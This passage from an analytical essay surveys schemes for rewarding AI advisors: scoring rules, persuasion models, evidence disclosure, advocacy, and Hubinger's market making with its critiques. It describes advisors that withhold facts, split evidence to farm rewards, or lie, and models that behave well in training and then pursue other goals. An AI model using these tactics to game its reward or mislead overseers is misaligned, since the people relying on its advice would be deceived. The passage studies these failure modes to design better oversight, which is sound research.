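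The fall in entropy fails the second condition because news can leave someone less certain. Ordinary distances between beliefs, including the absolute movement that rewarded detours, fail the third. Squared movement meets the conditions, and so does the information reward from Viteri and colleagues' comparison, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), usually called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the expected gain in log score, calculated using the new belief's probabilities, so the manager's drop from 95% to 50% earns 1.20 bits. On Savage's convex curve, a valid measure is the gap, at the new belief, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the old belief.

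For yes-or-no questions, Frankel and Kamenica also show that each valid measure is a weighted mixture of buy-or-don't-buy choices with different cutoffs. For example, the price of the dressing might be equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. News that moves the manager from 50% to 90% then matters only if the price is between $50,000 and $90,000, in which case it is worth $90,000 minus the price. Its average value over all prices is $8,000, which is half the squared movement times $100,000. The move from 50% to 1% is worth nothing at a price of $60,000, but its average value is about $12,000.

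So squared movement is a reasonable measure for a judge whose decisions could have any cutoff. Entropy weights each cutoff *r* by 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it gives the most weight to decisions that require near certainty. That might suit someone deciding whether a reactor is safe, but it is an odd default for someone buying dressings.

Frankel and Kamenica also prove that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward an advisor for delaying information. But all of this assumes that the new belief is correct. The condition that ensures an advisor is never penalized for raising doubt also rules out a penalty for a lie the judge believes.

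### Measuring what a signal could add

Where records of past decisions and outcomes exist, researchers can estimate the value of a signal without trusting anyone's beliefs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the *agent-complementary information value* of a signal *V* for an agent whose decisions are *D*:

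ACIV(*V*; *D*) = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

Here *R* is the average payoff of an ideal user who knows how the signals in brackets relate to the truth and always chooses the best action given them. The ideal user treats the agent's decisions as another signal. If people already use a piece of information, their decisions should reflect it, so adding it again gains little. A low value can also mean that the signal is irrelevant.

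To estimate the measure, one trains two models to predict outcomes, one from the decisions alone and the other from the decisions plus the signal. For each past case, one picks the best action under each prediction, scores both actions against what happened, and then averages the difference in scores across cases. Both the training and the scoring need the true outcomes. Testing signals one at a time can miss some of their value. An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of two random bits where the truth is whether they differ, so seeing one bit doesn't help but seeing both determines the answer.

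Guo, Wu and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts how much an AI helps people. They asked 421 participants to guess the prices of 12 houses each in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret. One AI model used noisy versions of all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. By the ACIV estimate, the first could reduce the error of an ideal user who already had people's guesses by 4.61 percentage points, and the second by only 2.00.

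In practice, the first model reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96, a much smaller gap than estimated. The first model's lead came from one version of the display, which highlighted the features through which the model added most to people's own guesses. With the highlights, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. If the groups were of similar size, the overall averages imply reductions of about 5.9 and 6.3 points without the highlights, so the second model helped slightly more despite having less to add. The measure describes what an ideal user could gain, and these participants benefited from the first model's advantage only when the display highlighted those features.

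Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to existing data. They compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using the results of two blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. Every model added information to the reports, and vice versa. VisionTransformer contained slightly more information than the other models. That ranking could depend on the payoff function, so they also tested many payoff functions to look for a Blackwell ordering.

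The other dataset came from an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, unaided human judgments about 15%, and human judgments made after seeing the AI's predictions about 30%. These figures measure what an ideal user could learn from each, so people lost more than half of the information in the predictions they saw. The 2024 analysis found that people made especially poor use of flickering faces, a cue the AI used well, and that showing them its predictions only partly reduced this difference.

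The measure has two drawbacks as a reward for the manager's advisor. It needs a set of comparable cases with known outcomes, and she has one dressing and no trial result. It also assumes a user who can work out what any advice implies. An advisor that recommended all the dressings that fail and no others would get the highest score, because the ideal user would know the pattern and do the opposite, but the manager would follow the advice and buy the dressings that fail.

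### What people lose when they combine evidence

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what an AI could add from what people extract. For squared error, log loss and related losses, they prove that

realised benefit = marginal value of the AI's signal − cost of misusing it

A signal's marginal value is what an ideal user would gain by adding it to what the person already knows. This can be much more than the signal is worth alone. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. With one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. With two independent flags, it is 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment when either flag alone would not be.

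The jump depends on the flags being independent. If the AI has only reread the doctor's notes, its flag adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 6.5%. A doctor who goes to 83.1% anyway is showing *correlation neglect*, treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann that found this habit, and work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

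They model the effect for a person estimating a number, such as how far a dressing lowers infections. Each source has a *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let the precisions be *τ*₀ for the prior, *τ*ₕ for the person's evidence and *τ*ₐ for the AI's, with *T* as their sum, and let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

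1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*²

The first term would be the whole error if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

If *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ are both 1, a person working alone has an expected error of 0.5. Suppose a weak AI with a precision of 0.5 draws 70% of its evidence from what the person already knows. An ideal user would reduce the error to 0.486. A person who counts the shared evidence twice would end up at 0.512, worse than with no AI, because double-counting adds 0.026 to the error and the AI's advice can remove only 0.014.

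When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps such a person. Above one half, the AI helps only if *τ*ₐ exceeds (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ)(2*λ* − 1), which is 0.8 in this example. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.06, its estimate alone is better than the one the person makes with its help. With an overlap of 75% or more, the pair never beats the better of the two alone. These thresholds come from a model with bell-curve errors and one specific bias, so they illustrate the effect and shouldn't guide a hospital's choices.

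The advisor's two pages may overlap heavily with the supplier's brochure, which the manager has already read. If so, she may count the same trial twice and grow more confident, and an entropy reward gives the advisor a higher score for that extra confidence. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap, but a developer still has to find out what the person knows.

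### When the advice chooses the action

Even after a year, the overseer may not know what the advice was worth. Its value is the difference between the outcome of the action she took and the outcome of the action she would have taken without it, and she sees only the first outcome. If the advisor talks her out of a dressing that works, she can't discover the mistake from the infection rates she observes.

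In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal always follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on the prediction and the result. Paying by the Brier score fails here, as it did with the intensive care forecasts, because the most predictable outcomes earn the highest scores. In their version of the score, an honest expert expects 1 for recommending a bad action with a certain outcome, but only 0.25 for recommending the best action if it has four equally likely outcomes.

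They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a payment avoids the problem only if it is a straight-line function of the principal's realised utility, with a slope that isn't negative. In effect, the expert holds shares in her project. If the principal sells the shares at a rising price, the number the expert buys also shows how well it expects the project to go. For gains that are positive on average, one such payment is *my* − *m*²/2, where *m* is the gain the expert predicts and *y* is the gain that occurs. If the true average is *μ*, the expected payment is *μ*²/2 − (*m* − *μ*)²/2. The first term makes the action with the highest *μ* the best recommendation, and the second makes *m* = *μ* the best report.

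The expected gain is also all the principal can learn about the outcome this way. Any payment that gives the expert a strict incentive to report the probability of a particular outcome, or how much the gain might vary, will sometimes make it more profitable to recommend a worse action. The manager could learn how much money to expect from the dressing, but she couldn't also pay for an honest estimate of the chance that it causes a rash.

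With several experts who each hold private evidence, the result also rules out paying for changes of belief. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that two pieces of evidence must earn the same expected payment if they imply the same expected utility for the principal, even if only one of them changes her plans. The only alternative they see is to pay for the value of an expert's information before anyone hears it, which is Howard's *V*. The result does not cover Hudson's joint scoring, whose main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same probabilities.

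Chen, Kash and colleagues found another way to get full, honest predictions for every action. The principal chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the action she took. If she buys against advice 5% of the time, she multiplies the score for those purchases by 20. On average, the advisor earns what it would have earned if she had tested every action. But she must sometimes take an action she believes is worse, and rarely chosen actions bring the advisor very large rewards or penalties. A hospital could limit the damage by randomising by ward instead of randomising the whole purchase. That would amount to running a trial, and as with shares in the project, the hospital could reward the advisor only once the infection rates came in.

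## What a self-interested advisor reveals

An advisor usually knows more than it passes on, and its reward influences what it leaves out. Economists model this with a sender, who has information or can get it, and a receiver, who acts on what the sender provides. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far the sender can steer the receiver without lying, even if the receiver reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants.

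### The prosecutor's best investigation

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result.

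With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation settled every case, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it returns "guilty" for 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge then believes each of these 60 people is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts them all, while knowing that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

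| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Expected fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% | 0.281 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | 0.881 |

The investigation that best serves the prosecutor lowers the judge's entropy on average but doesn't improve her decisions, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time with or without it. An advisor rewarded only when a hospital manager buys a dressing could exploit her in the same way. Suppose she initially thinks a dressing has a 50% chance of working and buys if the chance is at least 60%. The advisor would then recommend every dressing that works and two thirds of those that don't. She would buy 83% of the time and, on average, gain nothing from the advice.

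Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best investigation by graphing the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from 50% up. An investigation splits the judge's prior into possible posteriors, whose average must equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so every split that satisfies it comes from some investigation. If a split has two posteriors, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. He wants the line that is highest at the prior of 30%. That line runs from a belief of 0%, where his payoff is 0, to a belief of 50%, where it is 1, and its height at 30% is 0.6.

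Repeating this for every prior gives a curve that lies on or above the graph, which the paper calls the *concave closure*. The sender gains from persuasion at any prior where this curve is above the graph. If the sender's pay is strictly convex in the receiver's belief, the highest line joins the two ends of the graph, so full disclosure is best. If it is strictly concave, every line joining two points on the graph runs below it, so revealing nothing is best.

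### Changing the prosecutor's pay

Suppose the prosecutor instead gets one point for each bit by which he lowers the entropy of the judge's belief. His reward is now convex in that belief, because negative entropy is the convex curve associated with the log score. Full disclosure gets him 0.881 points on average and his old investigation only 0.281, so he tells the judge everything. Any other strictly proper score would have the same effect, since each has a strictly convex curve. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the link between scoring and persuasion to study traders who may withhold information.

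Rewarding agreement can produce either behaviour, depending on the details. An approval button that the judge presses when her probability of guilt is above 50% recreates the prosecutor's original reward. In consultancy, an advisor assigned to argue for guilt might instead earn the probability the judge gives to guilt. This reward is linear, and the judge's average posterior equals her prior, so every investigation earns 0.3 on average. If training raises the average reward of such an advisor, the increase must come from the judge's errors. In open consultancy, the advisor can argue for whichever answer the judge will end up finding more likely. Its reward is V-shaped in the judge's probability of guilt, and full disclosure earns 1, compared with 0.7 for silence or for the prosecutor's old investigation.

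Real advisors often earn a mixture of rewards. Suppose a conviction still earns the prosecutor 1 and each bit of entropy reduction earns him a bonus of *b*. Full disclosure then averages 0.3 + 0.881*b*, and the old investigation averages 0.6 + 0.281*b*. If *b* is below 0.5, he goes on running exactly the same investigation, and if it is above 0.5, he discloses everything. He never compromises, because his pay is convex on each side of the jump at 50%. A small bonus for information might therefore have no effect at all. (Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that the graph method also works for a sender who bears a cost proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty, which is this bonus with its sign reversed.)

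### Committing before the evidence arrives

These results assume a judge who, as Kamenica (2019) puts it, understands how the information was generated and responds to it by Bayes' rule. They also assume that the prosecutor commits to an investigation before knowing what it will find, and can't change or hide the result. *Bayesian persuasion*, a post by an economist on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to persuasive AI. A more basic obstacle, raised in the discussion there, is that listing all the possible states of the world will usually be impossible in practice.

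Suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and can say whatever he likes. His best policy requires him to say "innocent" for four in seven innocent defendants, but in each of those cases he would rather say "guilty". The judge knows this, so hearing "guilty" doesn't change her 30% estimate that a defendant is guilty, and she acquits everyone. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, for almost all preferences, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when its best policy involves randomizing, as the prosecutor's does for innocent defendants.

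Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of something like commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only trials whose designs the researchers registered in advance. Training also fixes an AI advisor's policy, but the judge sees only the advisor's answers.

This also matters for the entropy reward. In the earlier example of a judge at 80%, an advisor loses reward by passing on evidence that would move her down to 50%. Because reinforcement learning selects whole policies, it can reward full disclosure, but only if the judge changes how she interprets silence as the advisor's policy changes. If she keeps interpreting the advisor the same way, training will favour withholding such evidence.

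### Evidence the judge can check

Without commitment, a lot depends on whether the receiver can check what the sender says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into those where the sender can withhold information but not lie, and those where it can say anything without penalty. An AI advisor falls between the two, since it might cite a trial report that the manager can look up and then interpret it in ways she can't check.

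*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman who earns more when a buyer buys more. The salesman can hide any of his data about the product but can't misreport them. If his data are the best possible, he shows them. A buyer who sees nothing therefore knows that the data aren't the best, so a salesman with the second-best data does better to show them too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level, until a buyer who sees nothing concludes that the data are the worst possible. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, ends in full disclosure.

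In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always show the buyer all his data, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high for some data without being too low for other data. Since they are never too low, they must always equal the estimates the buyer would make from the full data.

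Unravelling would also fix the entropy reward. An advisor will show evidence that moves the judge from 80% to 95%. If she knows the advisor has evidence but is shown none, she can conclude that it would have moved her to 50% and go there herself, so the advisor gains nothing by withholding it.

This works only if she knows that the advisor is withholding something. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling stops when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. For example, suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier has a conclusive trial of its dressing. Silence could mean a failed trial or no trial, so it should lower her belief that the dressing works from 50% to 33%. If buying costs $30,000, she will still buy, so a supplier with a failed trial is better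 off keeping quiet.

The salesman also won't disclose everything if the buyer can't take it all in. In another version of Milgrom's model, she can absorb only a few of his observations, so he reports the most favourable ones. She corrects for this by assuming that the observations he left out are no better than the worst one he reported. An overseer who reads two pages of advice drawn from hundreds of studies should be equally suspicious of what was left out.

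Milgrom's salesman has a fixed set of data, but an advisor can often choose what to find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a sender runs experiments in private and shows only the results it likes. The receiver can verify what she sees but doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Under fairly general conditions, the sender does as well as it would with full commitment.

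In the paper's simplest example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer adopts it if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. A seller who can commit to running one test and reporting the result chooses a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Now suppose the seller can't commit and can hide failed tests. He can run at least one test, and after each test there is a 50% chance that he can run another. In one equilibrium, he uses a stricter test that passes only a fifth of the bad products, repeats it as often as he can, and shows a pass if he gets one. With the repeats, a bad product again has a one-third chance of passing at least once. The buyer allows for the hidden attempts, and a pass still makes her exactly 75% sure that the product is good.

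The result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment. It also requires that the receiver can respond to an unexpected report with an action the sender likes no better than any it is trying to bring about. Such a response always exists when the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth. So even a receiver who checks every result and allows for missing ones may learn no more than the prosecutor's judge did.

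### Talk that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied *cheap talk*, in which the sender's statements can't be verified and lying carries no direct penalty. They found that the sender in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. Suppose the dressing could lower infections by anything from 0% to 100%, with every figure equally likely, and the advisor wants the manager's estimate to be 10 points too high. The advisor can't credibly give her a precise figure, because it would add 10 points if she believed its figures, and 20 if she subtracted 10 to correct for that.

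The advisor can still say "low" or "high". If "low" means below 30%, the overseer estimates 15% when she hears "low" and 65% when she hears "high". When the true figure is 30%, the advisor wants her to believe 40%, which is halfway between those estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers "low" for smaller figures and "high" for larger ones, so both words keep their meaning. With this 10-point bias, no division into three or more ranges works. A larger bias lowers the boundary, and if the advisor wants her estimate to be 25 points too high, it can't tell her anything.

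The judge learns nothing from the prosecutor's cheap talk, because if a statement secured convictions, he would make it in every case. An entropy reward would remove his preference for convictions without giving him a reason to be honest. If the judge believed him, "guilty" and "innocent" would each make her certain and earn him the same 0.881 bits, whether or not the statement was true. Full disclosure was his best choice under that reward only because he had to report the real result.

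### Judges who overlook the selection

The receivers in these models always remember that the sender chose what to show them, but real judges may forget. Suppose a trial passes every dressing that works and a third of those that don't. One pass should raise the manager's belief that a dressing works from 50% to 75%. But if the supplier ran five independent trials and the advisor shows her only the best, a useless dressing had an 87% chance of at least one pass, so her belief should rise only to 54%. If she doesn't think to ask about other trials, she goes to 75% and buys. Such purchases lose her about $6,500 on average, and her expected log score falls by 0.15 bits, but the advisor still receives an entropy reward of 0.19 bits.

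Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how leaving out a single fact can increase an advisor's reward. A judge gives an event a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. For example, the event might be that the dressing halves infections on her wards. The first fact could be that infections halved at another hospital after it switched to the dressing, and the second that the other hospital started a hand-washing campaign in the same month.

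They use the log score with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), and compare the gains if the event occurs. The first fact alone then earns ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and both facts earn ln 2, or 0.693. But a judge who rewards the advisor right after reading has to average over both outcomes, using her new belief:

First fact alone: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311 nats

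Both facts: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044 nats

By this measure, the advisor earns seven times as much by leaving out the second fact. But anyone who knows both facts gives the event a 20% chance, so they expect the first fact alone to change the judge's score by 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.047 nats. If the advisor's reward were calculated after the outcome was known, it would earn more on average by mentioning both facts.

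A sufficiently suspicious judge could also correct for the omission. In the paper's figures, learning that there had been no hand-washing campaign would raise her estimate from 40% to 50%, so an advisor that knew this would mention it. If she knew that the advisor had looked into the question, she would infer from its silence that there had been a campaign and lower her estimate to 20%. She stays at 40% because she doesn't know there is anything to ask about, a problem the paper's marginal-value mechanism is meant to address.

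### When a second advisor helps

A second advisor could tell the manager about the campaign. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes a 1986 analysis by Milgrom and Roberts of a decision-maker who infers nothing from silence and knows only what people tell her. Such a decision-maker is more likely to receive a given piece of information if she has several advisors with conflicting interests. This helps the manager only if the second advisor knows about the campaign and gains by lowering her belief.

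Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* for using opposing advisors because they are easier to motivate to look for evidence. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues describe it, a decision-maker chooses between option A, option B and the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. She can't write a contract that depends on the evidence, so she pays according to the decision. Evidence for both options cancels out, so she keeps the status quo, as she would if no evidence had been found. An investigator who has found evidence for A therefore has no reason to look for evidence for B, because finding it would lose him his bonus.

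Suppose each search costs $1,000 and finds evidence 30% of the time. With one advocate for each option, an advocate wins if he finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about $4,760 for winning just covers the cost of his search. A single investigator who had to plan both searches in advance would need a bonus of about $8,330 whenever the decision departed from the status quo to do both. He would earn $3,500 on average for searches that cost him $2,000. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would make him do both.

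Beniers and colleagues show that the advantage shrinks when evidence arrives over time. Once A's advocate has found something, B's advocate can at best restore the status quo, so it stops searching unless the status quo also carries a reward, which it can sometimes earn without searching. The decision-maker can avoid this by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's bonus after seeing what the first found, but that either takes longer or leaves less time for each search. They also assume that advocates can't forge or hide evidence, so their argument covers effort but not lying. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also depend on the information provided, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

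A follow-up paper extends the prosecutor example to several senders. Each sender can add information but can't take away what the others have revealed, so an outcome is stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more. In the extended example, the defendant has a lawyer who wants an acquittal as much as the prosecutor wants a conviction. If the judge's probability of guilt is above 0% but below 50%, the prosecutor gains by running another investigation that sometimes raises it to 50%. If it is at least 50% but below 100%, the defence gains from an investigation that sometimes lowers it to just below 50%. Only certainty is stable, so the prosecutor and the defence together reveal everything.

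This conclusion depends on several conditions. Each sender must be able to design any investigation, including one that builds on what the others found. The senders must also want different things, since a second prosecutor would also be content with convicting 60%. Finally, their pay can't be linear in the judge's belief. If two debaters are each paid the probability the judge assigns to their own answer, every reporting policy gives them the same average pay, so in this model neither has a reason to reveal anything. Once they have seen the evidence, the debater it favours gains by showing it, but full disclosure then depends on Milgrom's conditions.

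Even when competition leads advisors to reveal more, they may still withhold some information. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses senders who each promote their own proposal to the same receiver. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but they reach full disclosure only in the limit of infinitely many. In the experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two senders together revealed more than a single sender did, and the receiver earned more, but the two still did not reach full disclosure.

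An extra advisor can also leave the judge worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, as *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows. An advisor with good news expects its silence to make the judge suspicious, but it also expects a second advisor's evidence to correct much of that suspicion. It therefore gains less by disclosing and may stay silent. If hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, the expected correction makes deception less worthwhile, and each advisor reveals more because of the other. A word limit makes disclosure costly for a debater, because each fact it includes takes space from another.

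## Paying an advisor for each change of mind

A judge can also draw out withheld evidence by paying the advisor when that evidence changes her conclusion. The researcher Katja Grace proposed this for a buyer who has a yes-or-no question and an expert she doesn't trust. The buyer can check that any piece of evidence is genuine, but the expert chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. So she pays the expert every time she changes her mind within an agreed period.

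Grace argues that an expert who wants as much of this money as possible must leave the buyer with the right conclusion, meaning the one she would draw from all of the expert's evidence. If the buyer held the wrong conclusion near the end of the period, the expert could reveal everything it had held back, change her mind once more and collect another payment. The expert may not need to show her all of its evidence, though.

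Suppose the expert has five genuine trial reports on the wound dressing, two favourable and three unfavourable. Each favourable report doubles the manager's odds that the dressing works, and each unfavourable one halves them. She starts at 50% and buys only above 60%. All five reports together would put her at 33%, so she shouldn't buy. An expert on commission would show her only the two favourable reports, which would take her to 80%. Under Grace's scheme, an expert who stopped there would miss a payment, because the other three reports would change her mind back. The expert earns even more by alternating favourable and unfavourable reports. The manager then goes to 67%, back to 50%, up to 67% and back to 50%, and her decision changes each time, so the expert earns four payments. The expert has no reason to show the fifth report, but the manager still ends up not buying.

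She wasn't going to buy at the start, and she wouldn't buy after seeing all five reports, so an expert that gave her all of them at once would have earned nothing. It could get paid only by first misleading her with real evidence.

The scheme depends on the buyer being able to check the evidence, and the manager can't check most of her advisor's two pages. The payments must also outweigh whatever else the expert wants. A supplier who makes $20,000 on the sale will leave the buyer at 80% unless changing her mind back pays more than that. Grace thinks the buyer doesn't have to follow the evidence reliably, as long as she has some chance of changing her mind once she has seen all of it. That chance gives the expert a reason to reveal the evidence, but a buyer with only a one-in-ten chance of responding to it will usually stay wrong.

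The buyer could also cheat by listening to the evidence and never admitting that it convinced her. Grace proposes tying the buyer's stated belief to an action, which she must take if the period ends without further evidence. A manager who privately reached 90% but denied it would then have to go without the dressing, at an expected cost of $30,000. If no action depends on the question, the buyer can commit to a bet instead. Grace adds that the scheme seems to work even for questions about what people ought to do, and that the expert needn't share or understand the buyer's values.

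Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) reports that Paul Christiano examined the scheme and eventually concluded that it was untenable. Christiano objected that an expert who plans ahead will split its information into arbitrarily small pieces to make the most money. Rewards for belief movement have the same flaw.

### Market making

Hubinger's proposal, which he later noticed was close to Grace's, rewards changes in a forecast of what the judge will believe. It trains two models, a predictor and a trader. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows.

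1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and forecasts the judge's final answer as a probability of "yes".
2. The trader, which can query the predictor, writes the argument that it expects to move this forecast the most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing or they run out of rounds.
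4. The judge reads all the arguments and states her own probability.

The predictor's loss in each round measures how far that round's forecast was from the judge's final probability. The further the forecast moves after the trader's argument, the lower the trader's loss. Neither loss depends on whether the dressing works. For example, suppose the forecasts are 50%, 80% and 40%, and the judge's final probability is 40%. The predictor missed by 10 points, then 40, then none, while the trader moved the forecast by 30 points and then by 40.

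With enough training, the predictor should learn to anticipate the arguments and give the judge's final answer in the first round. Hubinger would then deploy the predictor alone to predict what the judge would think after seeing all the relevant information. He would discard the trader because its objective is unstable. The predictor keeps learning to anticipate the trader's arguments, and once it anticipates all of them, none earns the trader any reward. A probability without reasons is of limited use, so he also describes a version for open-ended questions, in which the predictor gives a probability distribution over the answers the judge might write.

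The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a "no" share costs 60 cents, and a trader with $12 can influence the event. If she raises its probability to 70%, she can buy 30 "yes" shares worth $21 on average, for a profit of $9. If she lowers it to 10%, she can buy 20 "no" shares worth $18 on average, for a profit of $6. She profits from moving the probability in either direction, and earns more by moving it further. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody has a profitable way left to influence the event. In Hubinger's version, the event is the judge's final answer, so shares pay out according to what the judge believes, rather than what happens in the world as in ordinary prediction markets. Traders influence that answer with arguments, and the predictor sets the price.

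### Why the trader must not plan ahead

Christiano's objection applies to the trader too, unless the trader is *myopic*, meaning it tries to do well only in the current round. In the example of the five trial reports, suppose the predictor hasn't yet learned to anticipate further evidence. A myopic trader first shows all three unfavourable reports, because they move the forecast from 50% to 11%, a bigger change than the two favourable ones would make. In the next round it shows the favourable reports, which bring the forecast up to 33%. The two rounds reveal all the evidence and move the forecast 61 points in total. A trader that planned ahead could show one report at a time, alternating between the two kinds, and move the forecast 83 points.

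Hubinger sees the need for myopia as more of an advantage than a flaw, because he thinks almost any training scheme needs some form of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, a model that cares about more than the current episode might behave well during training so that developers deploy it, and then pursue other goals. Checking whether a model's planning extends past the end of an episode looks very hard to him, but market making only requires checking whether it plans over several steps at all, which should be easier. He suggests adding a penalty to both models' losses based on whether the judge, with the predictor's help, thinks they are myopic.

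The predictor needs this check too, because its forecasts can affect what they predict, as the intensive care forecasts did. Hubinger wants it to forecast as if its own output had no influence. He proposed all this as a target for training and did not claim to know how to make models reliably myopic.

### When the forecast settles on something false

A settled forecast means that the trader can't find an argument that would move it, but the judge may still be wrong. One reader of *AI safety via market making* imagined a first message that convinces the judge of an answer and persuades her to read nothing else. Every later forecast would then stay the same, and the trader would earn a large reward in the first round. The reader added that debate seems to have the same problem.

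In reply to another reader, Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might convince a judge more than any true one, even after she had seen every counterargument. He thought market making would probably settle on better answers than debate, since debate covers only the two positions the debaters choose, but he didn't hold this view strongly.

To discourage lying, he proposes attaching to each argument a copy of the trader as it was when it wrote that argument. In later rounds, the trader can question the copy, look for contradictions or inspect its internal workings. Exposing a lie would move the forecast back, which earns a reward, so the trader should learn that a lie won't shift the forecast for long. If the advisor had invented a trial, this method might reveal the invention. It wouldn't help if the trader believed its own false conclusion, or if the manager couldn't follow the argument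 exposing a lie.

Some questions may take the judge much longer to settle than any question in training. A reader compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. After a fixed number of rounds, that person's answer might depend mostly on background beliefs and psychology. Hubinger would stop only when the forecast had converged, but he said nobody really knows the facts about neural networks that determine how a predictor would handle slower questions. He guessed that scaling up then-current methods would produce a deceptive model.

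Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the forecast would settle on the truth. In his example, someone flips a very large number of coins, and the judge has to say how many came up heads. She can look only at coins that the trader reveals, and she counts half a head for each of the others. Each revealed coin moves her estimate by half a head, up or down. If the trader picks coins at random, the predictor can't know which ones she will see, so the trader keeps earning about 0.5 a round. The trader would earn nothing if the predictor settled on the true number, so it has a reason to keep its choices unpredictable.

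Hubinger replied that a myopic trader, in his sense, takes the predictor as given and chooses the best argument against it, without considering how its own habits affect the predictor. Shah asked how one would train such a trader, and guessed that the scheme wouldn't reach the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data. Hubinger answered that some training methods don't push against this kind of myopia, but that ensuring it would take an additional constraint. He said it was still largely unknown whether the constraint he proposed would work.

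### How much a judge can learn from short arguments

Shah also argued that market making can answer fewer questions than debate when the arguments are equally long. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas a judge in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments she reads, without trusting the model that wrote them.

He illustrated this with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and needs the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the sums of the two halves. If the total is wrong, either the halves don't add up to it, which the judge can check herself, or at least one half's sum is wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong sum, the first debater splits that half in two, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can read. She accepts the claims the opponent left alone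 because the opponent had an incentive to attack any false one. In market making, she has no such reason to believe a claim about half the list, so she would need about a thousand separate additions.

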